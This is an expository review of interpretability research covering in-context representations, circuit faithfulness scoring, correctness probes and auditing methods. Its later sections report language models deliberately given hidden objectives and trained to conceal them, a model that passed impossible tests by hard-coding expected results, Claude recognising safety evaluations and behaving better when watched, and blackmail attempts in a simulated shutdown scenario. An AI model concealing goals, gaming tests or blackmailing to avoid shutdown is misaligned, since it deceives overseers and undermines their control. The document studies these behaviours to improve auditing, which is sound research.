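Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether a prompt alone could connect words that have no particular connection in ordinary text, such as "city" and "wing". They placed such words on a grid, took a random walk from neighbour to neighbour, and wrote down each word they visited. They then gave this list to Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, without showing it the grid.

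As the list grew longer, the model suddenly became much better at choosing a neighbour of the current word as the next word. The activations for the words also gradually took on the layout of the grid.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the main result with four other models, which had 4 to 27 billion parameters. One of their measures compares the distances between neighbouring words with the distances between all words:

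*E* = Σ *A*(*i*,*j*) ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖² / Σ ‖*h*(*i*) − *h*(*j*)‖²

Here *h*(*i*) is the average activation vector for word *i*, and *A*(*i*,*j*) is 1 if the two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose the hidden layout is a line with "city", "wing" and "salt" in that order, and each word has a single activation. If the activations are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance is 1 for each pair of neighbours and 4 for the remaining pair, so *E* is 2/6 = 0.33. If "wing" and "salt" swap values, *E* rises to 5/6 = 0.83. A lower value means neighbours are closer together relative to other pairs.

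In general, the layout became clearer as the list grew. For some combinations of model and layout, it appeared early and then faded.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes a dispute about what the original result means. In a blog post, Arditi identified induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B and argued that they fully explain the jump in accuracy. An induction head finds earlier occurrences of the current word and predicts whatever came next. In a random walk, every word that followed "city" was one of its neighbours, so copying any of them gives a valid next step. The model could do this without any information about the grid as a whole.

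This explanation is about the model's predictions, but the layout in its activations might have a similarly local cause. If the model mixes information about adjacent words in the list into each word's activations, the activations for neighbours on the grid will become more alike. A researcher could then recover a map from the activations even though no part of the network had computed or used one.

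### Does the model use the map?

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the layout for anything other than continuing the list. They call a representation inert in a context if a researcher can decode it but it plays no part in the model's response.

In the first experiment, the random walk was sometimes the start of the model's own reply, which it only had to continue. At other times the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word after a few formatting tokens. The models did well when continuing their own reply but struggled when the walk was in the user's message, although the layout was about equally clear in their activations in both conditions. Longer walks didn't help.

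Induction heads could explain much of this difference. They look up what followed earlier occurrences of the word the model has just read, which is a word on the grid only when the walk continues without interruption. After formatting tokens, the model must first find the last word of the walk and then do this lookup.

The second experiment required more than finding a neighbour. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The models reached about 40% accuracy on a 4×4 grid with both the one-step and two-step rules, which Lepori and colleagues call nontrivial. Simple guessing would come fairly close:

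- For the one-step rule, choosing at random among the words that appeared next to the query in the walk would be right 33% of the time.
- For the two-step rule, the prompt contained six examples, which use 12 of the 16 words. The query uses another. Choosing at random among the three words left would also be right 33% of the time.

The models did much better when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, with some getting more than 75% right on the same grid, so learning the rule was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues also found that the layout was less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. They concluded that the representations were largely inert.

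The experiments did not involve editing the activations, so this conclusion rests on the wrong answers and the fading layout. Editing them might still show that the representation has a weak influence. The results show that finding a map in a model's activations is poor evidence that the model can navigate by it.

The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write out their reasoning before answering. Some did well when the words lay on a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models had almost perfect scores when they received the coordinates. Removing the written reasoning lowered the larger Gemini model's accuracy but sometimes raised the smaller one's. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The companies do not release the models' activations, so these results cover only behaviour.

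### Renamed blocks

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) applied Park and colleagues' method to long written reasoning about Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks with four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. A harder version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and states with unrelated words. "Attack Block A" might mean picking up A, and "feast Block C from Block A" might mean unstacking C from A. The prompt gives the rules for each action, so a model can still work out a solution.

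Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 300 four-block puzzles, each in 15 different namings. The model solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles. Its accuracy on the renamed ones ranged from 5% to 48%, except for one naming made of random letters, where it scored 65%. With that naming, the model identified the puzzle as Blocksworld and used about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. The researchers left this naming out of the analysis because the model was translating the strings into familiar actions.

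For each of the other namings, they collected the activations for each action word at different points in the traces, averaged them over a short stretch of text and subtracted the average for all four actions. They then averaged across "attack", "illuminate", "swim" and the other words for picking up a block to get a vector for that action that did not depend on its name.

The vectors for the same action became more alike across namings as the reasoning went on, up to about 7,000 tokens. The finding from the word grid was similar, but this trace is much more realistic. The researchers could check this because they had assigned the names and knew which action each word stood for.

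They then tested whether the change helps the model to solve puzzles. They took vectors from late in successful traces and blended them into the activations for the action words early in new traces:

*h′* = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*

They rescaled *h′* to the length of *h* so that the intervention changed only its direction. The model then continued its reasoning on 100 puzzles that had not been used to compute the vectors.

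Accuracy rose from 33% to 43% in one naming. This is the paper's most prominent result, but it comes from the best of four layers, and with 100 puzzles the standard error of a single accuracy is about 5 points. The average change over 14 namings was much smaller, as the table shows (in percentage points).

| Layer | Vectors from the same naming | Vectors averaged over namings | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
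| 20 | +1.6 | +1.8 | −0.4 |
| 30 | +0.6 | +1.4 | – |
| 40 | +0.6 | +1.4 | – |
| 50 | +0.4 | +0.9 | – |

The standard errors are between 0.6 and 1.3 points. Three of the eight gains from real vectors are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but none would be after a standard correction for running eight tests. All eight gains are positive, which is some support for a real effect, but the results are not independent because they share the same puzzles.

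The controls also complicate the result. Adding random vectors in early layers improved accuracy, perhaps because they disrupted the ordinary meaning of words like "attack". In a smaller test, the researchers shuffled the vectors so that, for example, the word for picking up received the vector for stacking. This lowered accuracy in the middle layers, as one would expect if the vectors carry the meaning of each action. From layer 30 onwards, however, the shuffled vectors helped about as much as the correct ones. Gains in those layers are therefore weak evidence that the model benefited from information about which action each word meant.

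Two other interventions give somewhat better evidence for the causal claim, though the effect is small. Subtracting an action's own vector from the activations reduced accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points more than subtracting a shuffled one, give or take about 1 point. Replacing the activations for action words with vectors averaged over namings also worked better when the vectors matched the actions. But the model kept reasonable accuracy when every action word received the same vector, so it must get much of the information it needs from elsewhere in the text.

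Kharlapenko and colleagues also ran QwQ-32B's traces through the base model it was trained from. The base model's activations changed in a similar way, though slightly more slowly, so the ability to adapt representations doesn't seem to come from training on reasoning. That training may instead teach the model to write the long text in which the adaptation happens. Steering the base model brought no noticeable improvement, because the model broke down on such long texts.

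These results are compatible with the failures Lepori and colleagues found. QwQ-32B used the new meanings in the puzzle that produced them, whereas the models on the word grid had to apply a layout to a new task. A model may be able to use a representation in the task that produced it but not in a new one. The steering result also comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. Kharlapenko and colleagues expect it to hold for other planning problems with a fixed set of actions, such as the Towers of Hanoi, but leave open whether it extends to less constrained reasoning.

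### Reading correctness and steering towards it

Zhang and colleagues were able to use a probe for correctness to stop large models' reasoning early, but steering along correctness directions did not reliably help Nwadike and colleagues' small ChainSearch model. Because the two studies used the signal for different purposes, these results don't show that a signal useful in large models becomes useless in a small one.

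Suppose a model writes the right answer after 2,000 tokens and uses another 3,000 to check it, which Zhang and colleagues call overthinking. A probe that detects that the answer is correct can save those 3,000 tokens, because the model has already written the answer. If a trace contains only wrong answers, the probe may identify each of them as wrong, but that doesn't supply the right one. Steering towards "correct" is supposed to make the model find an answer it would otherwise have missed, so a probe's success at early stopping doesn't show that steering will work.

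| | Large models, natural traces | ChainSearch model |
|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read correctness? | Yes | Yes |
| Does stopping on the signal save text? | Yes, 24% | Not tested |
| Does steering along it improve answers? | Not tested | No consistent gain |

Only the first row has results for both kinds of model, and they agree. A stopping rule would probably save little in ChainSearch, because its traces already end soon after the search reaches the target. Steering a large model would be more informative, but Zhang and colleagues' probes might not be the right starting point because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, they read the last layer, where the network has already done nearly all its computation for the current token.

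The ChainSearch results also suggest that the best direction for predicting correctness may not be the best one for producing it. Nwadike and colleagues compared their predictive directions with one they had optimised to make a correct final expression more likely. Outside the attention heads, the predictive directions overlapped with it about as much as random directions would. Steering made the model's next move more likely to keep the target reachable in a few puzzles and less likely in a few others.

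Other studies have improved large models' answers by steering, for example by reducing excessive reflection and excessive switching between approaches. Nwadike and colleagues argue that if changing these behaviours makes answers more accurate, a direction optimised for correctness should recover the same benefit. This would follow only if the model has such behaviours to correct. A small model trained on a search program's logs may not, so its failure to improve is weak evidence about what steering can do in a larger model.

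The evidence from natural traces is also incomplete, because Zhang and colleagues limited reasoning to 10,000 tokens and left unfinished traces out of some analyses. When Nwadike and colleagues ran one of the models on a set of competition problems, 56.7% of its traces exceeded that limit. If the model is lost in most unfinished traces, the probe's accuracy on finished traces may not show how well it would work on unfinished ones.

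### When the better circuit gets the lower score

The studies of correctness tested whether a finding carried over. Research on circuits shows more clearly whether a method carries over. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behaviour. To test it, they keep the circuit, replace the signals that reach it from the rest of the network, and compare the output with that of the whole network. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness.

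The replacement signals often come from running the network on a different prompt. Researchers call this resampling, but it is unrelated to running a model many times from the same partial trace.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits to check whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also does better on a separate test. Their main faithfulness score is the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the whole network, so higher is better. The separate test measures how often the circuit and the whole network give the same answer on 100 new prompts. They call a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score does worse on this test.

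A misranking can occur simply because the two tests measure different things. Suppose the whole network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. Circuit A gives them 0.95 and 0.05, while circuit B gives them 0.45 and 0.55. Only circuit A gives the same top answer as the network, but its divergence from the network is 0.69, compared with 0.02 for circuit B. The faithfulness score therefore ranks B higher.

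Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench networks, which researchers had built specific mechanisms into during training, and four tasks for which earlier studies had found circuits in ordinary language models. In one of those tasks, the model must identify which of two people in a sentence receives something. In another, it must complete a span of years with a later year.

They first made candidate circuits by hand, swapping some components of the known circuit for components outside it. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, faithfulness misranked between 0.7% and 16.3% of candidate pairs in the ten networks with known mechanisms, and 4.5% or less in nine of them. In the four language-model tasks, the rate was between 4.4% and 7.8%. These errors came from the scoring, since the circuits were made by hand and not by a search method.

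The choice of replacement could matter a great deal. On the task with years, the rate rose from 4.4% to 53.4% when the researchers replaced the outside signals with zeros.

They then compared circuits found by four automated methods. ACDC removes connections and checks the effect, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The table shows the share of pairs that faithfulness misranked, again with signals from other prompts.

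| Search method | Networks with known mechanisms | Pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| Edge-SP | 16.2% | 13.2% |

EAP-IG had the lowest misranking rate on the networks with known mechanisms and the highest on the language models, while the reverse was true of Edge-SP. A researcher who used the results on known mechanisms to decide where to trust faithfulness scores would have been misled. EAP-IG's rate was low on the known mechanisms partly because nearly all of its circuits there gave the same answers as the whole network. Many pairs were therefore tied, and ties don't count as misrankings, so the low rate reflects an easy choice and isn't evidence that the score ranks circuits well.

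Most of these mistakes were small. Among the misranked pairs of discovered circuits for the language models, the lower-scoring circuit was better by only one or two percentage points on average. With 100 test prompts, a 98% rate of agreement between a circuit and the network has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Testing both circuits on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty about their difference, but chance probably decided which circuit counted as better in some pairs. Chance can't explain all the mistakes, because 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs of handmade circuits for the language models differed by at least 5 points.

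Geng and colleagues suspected the replaced signals were part of the cause. A component inside the circuit may depend on signals from outside it, so replacing those signals changes how the component behaves. One circuit might then score better than another because the replacements disrupt it less, rather than because it is closer to what the network normally does.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a difference of at least half a point. For each pair, they restored some of the original outside signals and checked whether the ranking reversed. They tried up to 50 random sets of connections per pair and counted a success only if the same set also corrected the ranking on new prompts. They succeeded for 96 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

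The result supports Geng and colleagues' explanation, but 96% is the success rate of a long search on selected cases, not the share of all misrankings caused by altered signals. They acknowledge that the restored signals may also provide information that the circuit would not have computed itself. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs and counting how many it reverses would be a useful control.

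The study's standard for the better circuit is also limited because it compares answers, and a circuit can give the right answers without containing the real mechanism. The study therefore shows that a common score can fail to pick the circuit that best reproduces the network's behaviour, which is easier than picking the true mechanism.

### What a passed test is worth

A test can become less reliable in a new setting even if its results look the same. For example, if 30 of 100 claims that a network represents some piece of information are true, a test that passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones will pass 27 true claims and 7 false ones. A claim that passes then has a 27/34, or 79%, chance of being true.

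Now suppose that in natural traces the same test passes 40% of false claims, because the text contains more misleading cues. It still passes 27 true claims but also passes 28 false ones, so a claim that passes has a 27/55, or 49%, chance of being true.

In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are true, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate,

P(true | passed) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

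The numbers here are illustrative. Misranking rates can't replace *f*, because they describe choices between two circuits, not how often a single false claim passes.

The table also includes a test that misses more true claims. In every row, a claim has a 0.3 chance of being true before the test.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that the claim is true if it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
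| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |

Researchers can estimate both rates in a toy world by testing claims they know to be true or false. They usually can't do this with natural traces, so they may keep trusting a pass as if the toy-world figure of 0.79 still applied.

Success at an earlier stage can raise the starting probability at the next. A result in Countdown might make it reasonable to give the corresponding claim about a language model a starting probability of 0.5 instead of 0.3. If the claim then passes the test with the higher false-alarm rate, its probability becomes 0.69 instead of 0.49. Trott asks how far to raise the starting probability, and the answer depends on how much the two models and tasks have in common.

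### When the stages disagree

The stages often test different claims, and when they do, their results don't count against each other. For example, a model's activations can contain a map of a grid even if the model can't apply a rule to that map, although both may sound like the same claim about understanding the grid. Similarly, it may be possible to read correctness from the activations but not to steer the model towards it.

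If the same claim passes in a toy world but fails in natural traces, the method may have stopped working. Failing a test that detects only half of true claims would lower the claim's probability from 0.3 to 0.19, which is far from a refutation. The researcher needs to know whether the method can still find something known to be in the new network. If it can, the failure is much stronger evidence that the finding doesn't extend to that network.

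If a claim fails in the toy task but holds in natural traces, researchers should check whether shortcuts in the text explain the success. Another possible explanation is that the large model has an ability the small one lacks. Training the small model on more varied data, or testing models of several sizes on the same puzzle, could help separate these explanations.

Agreement between the stages can mislead too. A probe might find a dead-end signal in both a Countdown model and a language model even though the two compute it differently. One might compare the remaining numbers with the target while the other counts failed attempts. They would then behave differently on a problem where the first attempts fail but the current one is sound.

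## Can a study have known answers and realistic models at once?

Nobody can label everything that happens inside a large language model, but researchers can make a known change to the model and check whether a method finds it. They can also leave the model unchanged and give it a task whose state a program records. Both designs use a realistic network, and both provide ground truth about the change or the task's state rather than the network's mechanism.

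### Planting a behaviour and hunting for it

Marks and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on new material) to give it a hidden objective. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who later examined the same model, report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that its training taught it that reward models have fixed biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The training also taught it to cater to those biases and conceal this from users. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the training, four teams that didn't know the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded.

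With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team also can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built many more targets and used a language model to investigate them. An earlier project had also used a language model to investigate the Marks model.

They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3, an openly available model with 70 billion parameters. One copy always flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways:

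- For training by demonstration, they used 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- For training by description, they used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, behaved in this way. They then told the trained model that it was PRISM-4.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The milder training used answers rewritten to remove the confession, and the stronger training also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

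The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that at least one guess matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of target and tools got 16 runs.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
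| Writing the start of the target's replies, with many prompts generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with prompts generated automatically | 53.2% |
| Having the target continue plain text, with prompts generated automatically | 58.0% |

When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the last three tools, its success rate was about the same as with chat alone.

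Tools that read or changed activations helped with only one group of models, those trained by description and given the milder training against confession. There they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they did three to four percentage points worse than chat alone. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers, while developing the tools, tried out designs on six of the 14 models in the group where the tools helped and on none with the stronger training.

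How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. Asking the models to continue plain text worked in more than 80% of runs on those trained by description, probably because they had learned from plain documents and wrote more of the same when asked to continue one. The investigator may then have succeeded by recovering the training material, without learning much about how the network represents the behaviour.

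The success rate measures the tool and the investigator together, so a run can fail even when the tool finds a good clue. One target model wrote code that passed impossible tests by copying in the expected results. A sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

The answer key is also incomplete. Llama 3.3 had quirks before anyone planted anything, and an investigator that discovers one of those gets no credit. All 56 models contain a planted behaviour, and a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, so the scores are detection rates. Estimating how often a method raises a false alarm would require models with nothing planted.

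### The marks that narrow training leaves

Planting may also make a behaviour easier to find than it would be if it had arisen by itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this by running models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages of unrelated text. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the average change in a middle layer's activations:

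δ = mean(*h*(after) − *h*(before))

δ contained information about the fine-tuning, even though the passages had nothing to do with it. One of the models had learned false claims about baking cakes. When the researchers translated its δ into words, "culinary" ranked near the top. They then added a multiple of δ to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the model wrote about a cake-baking method.

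They repeated the analysis on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using GPT-5 as the investigator. Given the results of the analysis and five queries, GPT-5 identified the broad objective for 91% of the models. An investigator with 50 queries but no analysis did so for 39%. This standard was lenient, since the investigator only had to name the topic when a model had been trained on false facts. Under a stricter standard that required specific details, the rates were 30% with the analysis and 1% without it.

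Minder and colleagues suspected that δ came from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a network can reduce its prediction errors by treating all text as if it were about cakes. To test for this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model and left the rest unchanged, as in the Othello swap along one direction. For example, if δ points along the first of two activations, which are (5, 2) after fine-tuning and (1, 3) before it, the result is (1, 2). In all three models tested, the replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the models, as expected if δ came from overfitting. They became slightly worse in the third, but replacing unrelated directions in that model did about as much damage.

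Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left weak marks or none. Training on a single field left marks of intermediate strength. A method that works well on planted behaviours may therefore have much less evidence to work with in a model whose behaviour came from ordinary training.

Minder and colleagues tried to remove the marks by mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the marks considerably. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade was no longer above the one for naming the topic. However, the models also absorbed the planted facts less well. In the smallest Llama model, the mixture with the least unrelated text eliminated the marks but also part of the belief that the researchers were trying to plant. The researchers recommend adding as much unrelated text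 as possible without losing the planted objective, and they warn that other artefacts may remain.

The AuditBench results fit this account but don't confirm it. Half of the conversations in the demonstration data were ordinary, and the models trained on that data were harder to audit than the models trained by description. But the two groups' training data also differed in format and amount. Sheshadri and colleagues list narrow fine-tuning as a limitation.

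### Tasks whose state a program records

Researchers can avoid these artefacts by not changing the model's training and by choosing tasks done in software. When a model repairs a program, the computer can save each version of the code and every test result. When the model uses a website, the computer can record each page it visits and each form it fills in.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on eight kinds of task that require keeping track of an exact state. The tasks include SWE-Bench, where the model fixes bugs in real software projects; WebArena, where it carries out errands on websites; and SQL-Multi, where it plans database queries that combine several tables. They also used permutation puzzles, in which the model must turn one ordering into another with a fixed set of moves.

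They measured when a model loses track by comparing the states it claims in its written reasoning with the states its moves actually produce. Here is a small invented example.

| Move | True state | State the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABC | ABC |
| Swap the first two | BAC | BAC |
| Swap the last two | BCA | ACB |
| Swap the first two | CBA | CAB |

The first error comes at the third state. The last line is also wrong, but only because the model correctly applied the final move to a state that was already wrong. One measure divides the number of states that appear on both lists by the number of different states that appear on either. Here that is 2/6, or 0.33.

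On the permutation puzzles, GPT-4o solved 78% of those that needed ten moves, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. If the chance of an error had been the same at every move, a model that survives ten moves 78% of the time would survive 30 moves 0.78³, or 47%, of the time. Guo and colleagues propose that errors become more likely as the reasoning gets longer:

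ε(*d*) = ε₀ + *cd*

where ε(*d*) is the chance of an error at step *d*. The chance of getting through *m* steps without an error is then at most

exp(−*m*ε₀ − *cm*(*m* + 1)/2)

With ε₀ = 0.02 and *c* = 0.001, the formula gives 77% for ten steps, 34% for 30 and 10% for 50. The close match is expected because they fitted the formula to the accuracy curve.

They suggest that the error rate rises because the model's attention spreads over more tokens as the text grows, making the current state harder to retrieve. Attention did become more spread out, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the increase their formula needs. The rest would have to come from weakening attention to the most important tokens, which they did not measure separately. A record of states can thus locate the step where a model went wrong without showing what went wrong inside it.

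Recorded states also lack the reachability label that made Countdown so useful, because a solver can't try every possible edit to a program. A failed test shows that the repair isn't finished, but not whether the approach could still work. Researchers could estimate that by resampling, but the result would depend on the model.

When software reports the state back to the model, a probe may only be detecting that text, such as the remaining numbers in a Countdown log. Probes are probably most informative after an uncorrected error, when the true state and the written state differ. In the example, a probe might show that the activations still contain BCA after the model has written ACB, which neither the program's record nor the model's text could show.

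Tools can move the tracking entirely out of the network and into software. With tools, the models solved 76% to 94% of the permutation puzzles, compared with 17% to 42% by written reasoning alone. That is a clear improvement for anyone who needs the puzzles solved, but it doesn't help a researcher study how the network itself tracks a state.

### The case against starting with toys

Researchers in causal inference, who design algorithms to infer causes and effects from data, had a similar argument some years earlier. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, surveyed 111 papers from the field. Of the 91 that included any tests, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those used only synthetic data. Most such algorithms are meant to predict the effects of interventions, but only six papers tested those predictions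 using data from a real system.

Two of their objections apply directly to toy worlds. The first is that people tend to generate data that match their own assumptions, so a researcher whose algorithm outputs a certain kind of diagram will usually generate data from that kind of diagram. In interpretability, someone who expects networks to store information along straight lines could easily plant a mechanism that does so, then take a linear probe's success in finding it as evidence that the probe works. The second is that synthetic data can't contain influences nobody has thought of.

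Gentzel and colleagues showed that the choice matters. They ran large software systems repeatedly under different settings to learn the true effects. They then made artificial copies of the data, using one of two algorithms to learn a causal model and generate new data from it. When they scored three algorithms on the copies, the results varied considerably depending on which algorithm had produced the copy, even though both copies imitated the same system.

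In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) asks his colleagues to analyse problems that matter instead of working only on toy problems and hoping that someone else will apply the methods. His example is a version of GPT-4o that became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of circuits or activations contributed. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story for interpretability in safety.

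Neel Nanda, who worked on the Othello and modular addition studies, leads a Google DeepMind team that has, for related reasons, given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains, the team now starts from a problem in current large models and measures progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for the real goal. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to that goal.

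The team's main evidence is its own experience with sparse autoencoders, which it worked on for much of 2024. It judged new versions largely by how accurately they rebuilt a network's activations from a small number of dictionary items. These scores improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy would be enough, or for what. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the dictionary items would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

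One example of the work the team has in mind comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it had learned to recognise them. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and, according to the team, worked better than sparse autoencoders. This case came slightly too late for Potts to count.

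That case also shows why a practical test can't replace a controlled one. The 8% might have appeared because the model no longer recognised the test, or because the vector damaged something else, such as the model's tendency to behave well. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. A researcher could make progress on it by building test recognition into a smaller model and checking whether the same method removes only that.

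A method can also score well on a benchmark for the wrong reason. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it should lie now. It would get a perfect score on a set of obvious lies but miss strategic deception. To find the flaw, researchers have to vary the wording while keeping the deception the same, which is far easier with artificial examples.

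Gentzel and colleagues likewise want to keep synthetic tests and add real data, because synthetic data let researchers change one condition at a time and diagnose specific faults. They also found that in 16 of the 61 papers with real data, the only check was whether the results seemed sensible. They warn that without known answers, it is easy to see meaning where there is none.

The disagreement is thus mostly about which kind of model to study first and for how long. Nanda's team counts the discovery that Othello networks represent the board as an achievement of interpretability, and its proxy tasks include finding goals planted in models. A researcher who follows the team's advice might start with a strange behaviour in a large model and build a toy case later, once there is an explanation to test.

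### Unspoken steps in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues made both representation claims and causal claims about commercial models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a pattern of activations tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. For each layer, they measured how small changes in its activations affect the activations of the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

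*J* = mean(∂*h*(final)/∂*h*(layer))

Multiplying a layer's activations by *J* and then applying the model's usual conversion from final activations to words gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Each word also gets a direction in the layer's activations.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these directions form a small set of representations that the model can report and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside them. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" available to many brain processes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

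One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens ranks it highly in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this with 50 questions that require one unspoken step. The exchange produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The direction for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", so they also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the animal to find the answer.

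Another experiment separates the two kinds of claim unusually well. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said French when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so reading the activations could not have shown which tasks depended on it. The contrast was sharp, though the experiment covered only eight passages.

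No complete account of Claude's mechanism was available to check any of this against. The table lists what the researchers relied on instead.

| What they knew | What they checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The unspoken step a question calls for | Whether the word appears in the lens | Whether the model uses it |
| The answer that a different step would give | Whether exchanging the steps produces that answer | Whether the model normally takes the same route on other questions |
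| The size of each edit | Whether equally large edits outside the proposed set do as much | Whether the lens has found all the representations that matter |
| The objective planted in a model | Whether related words appear there but not in an unmodified model | Whether they reflect the objective or the training material |

Most of the known answers come from very small problems. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 reaching the top in that order through the layers of Claude Opus 4.5. These values are easy to work out by hand. The study combines known answers with a realistic model by keeping the task simple, so its best-controlled results concern questions much easier than the work people give to Claude.

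On more realistic tasks, the checks are weaker. In one test, the model learns from emails that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Both changes would be expected if the model had recognised the test and behaved better because of it. But the researchers compared these results with runs where they removed nothing, so removing a similar number of unrelated directions would be a useful control.

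Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces comments that the company invited from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic was still revising the report while they discussed it, partly in response to their questions. Because they helped shape the study, their comments are a less independent test of its results.

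Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to the model with the hidden objective about reward models. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never did in a version of the model without the planted objective. The researchers interpret this as a persistent representation of the objective. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in narrowly trained models, where the topic of the training material could be detected even on unrelated text.

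The same doubt applies less strongly to another planted model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared when it answered ordinary coding requests, even when it had only read documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. They did not appear on prompts unrelated to code, so the training can't have caused them to appear on all text. For the model with the hidden objective, researchers could repeat the planting with ordinary text mixed in, confirm that the model still caters to the biases, and look for the two words again.
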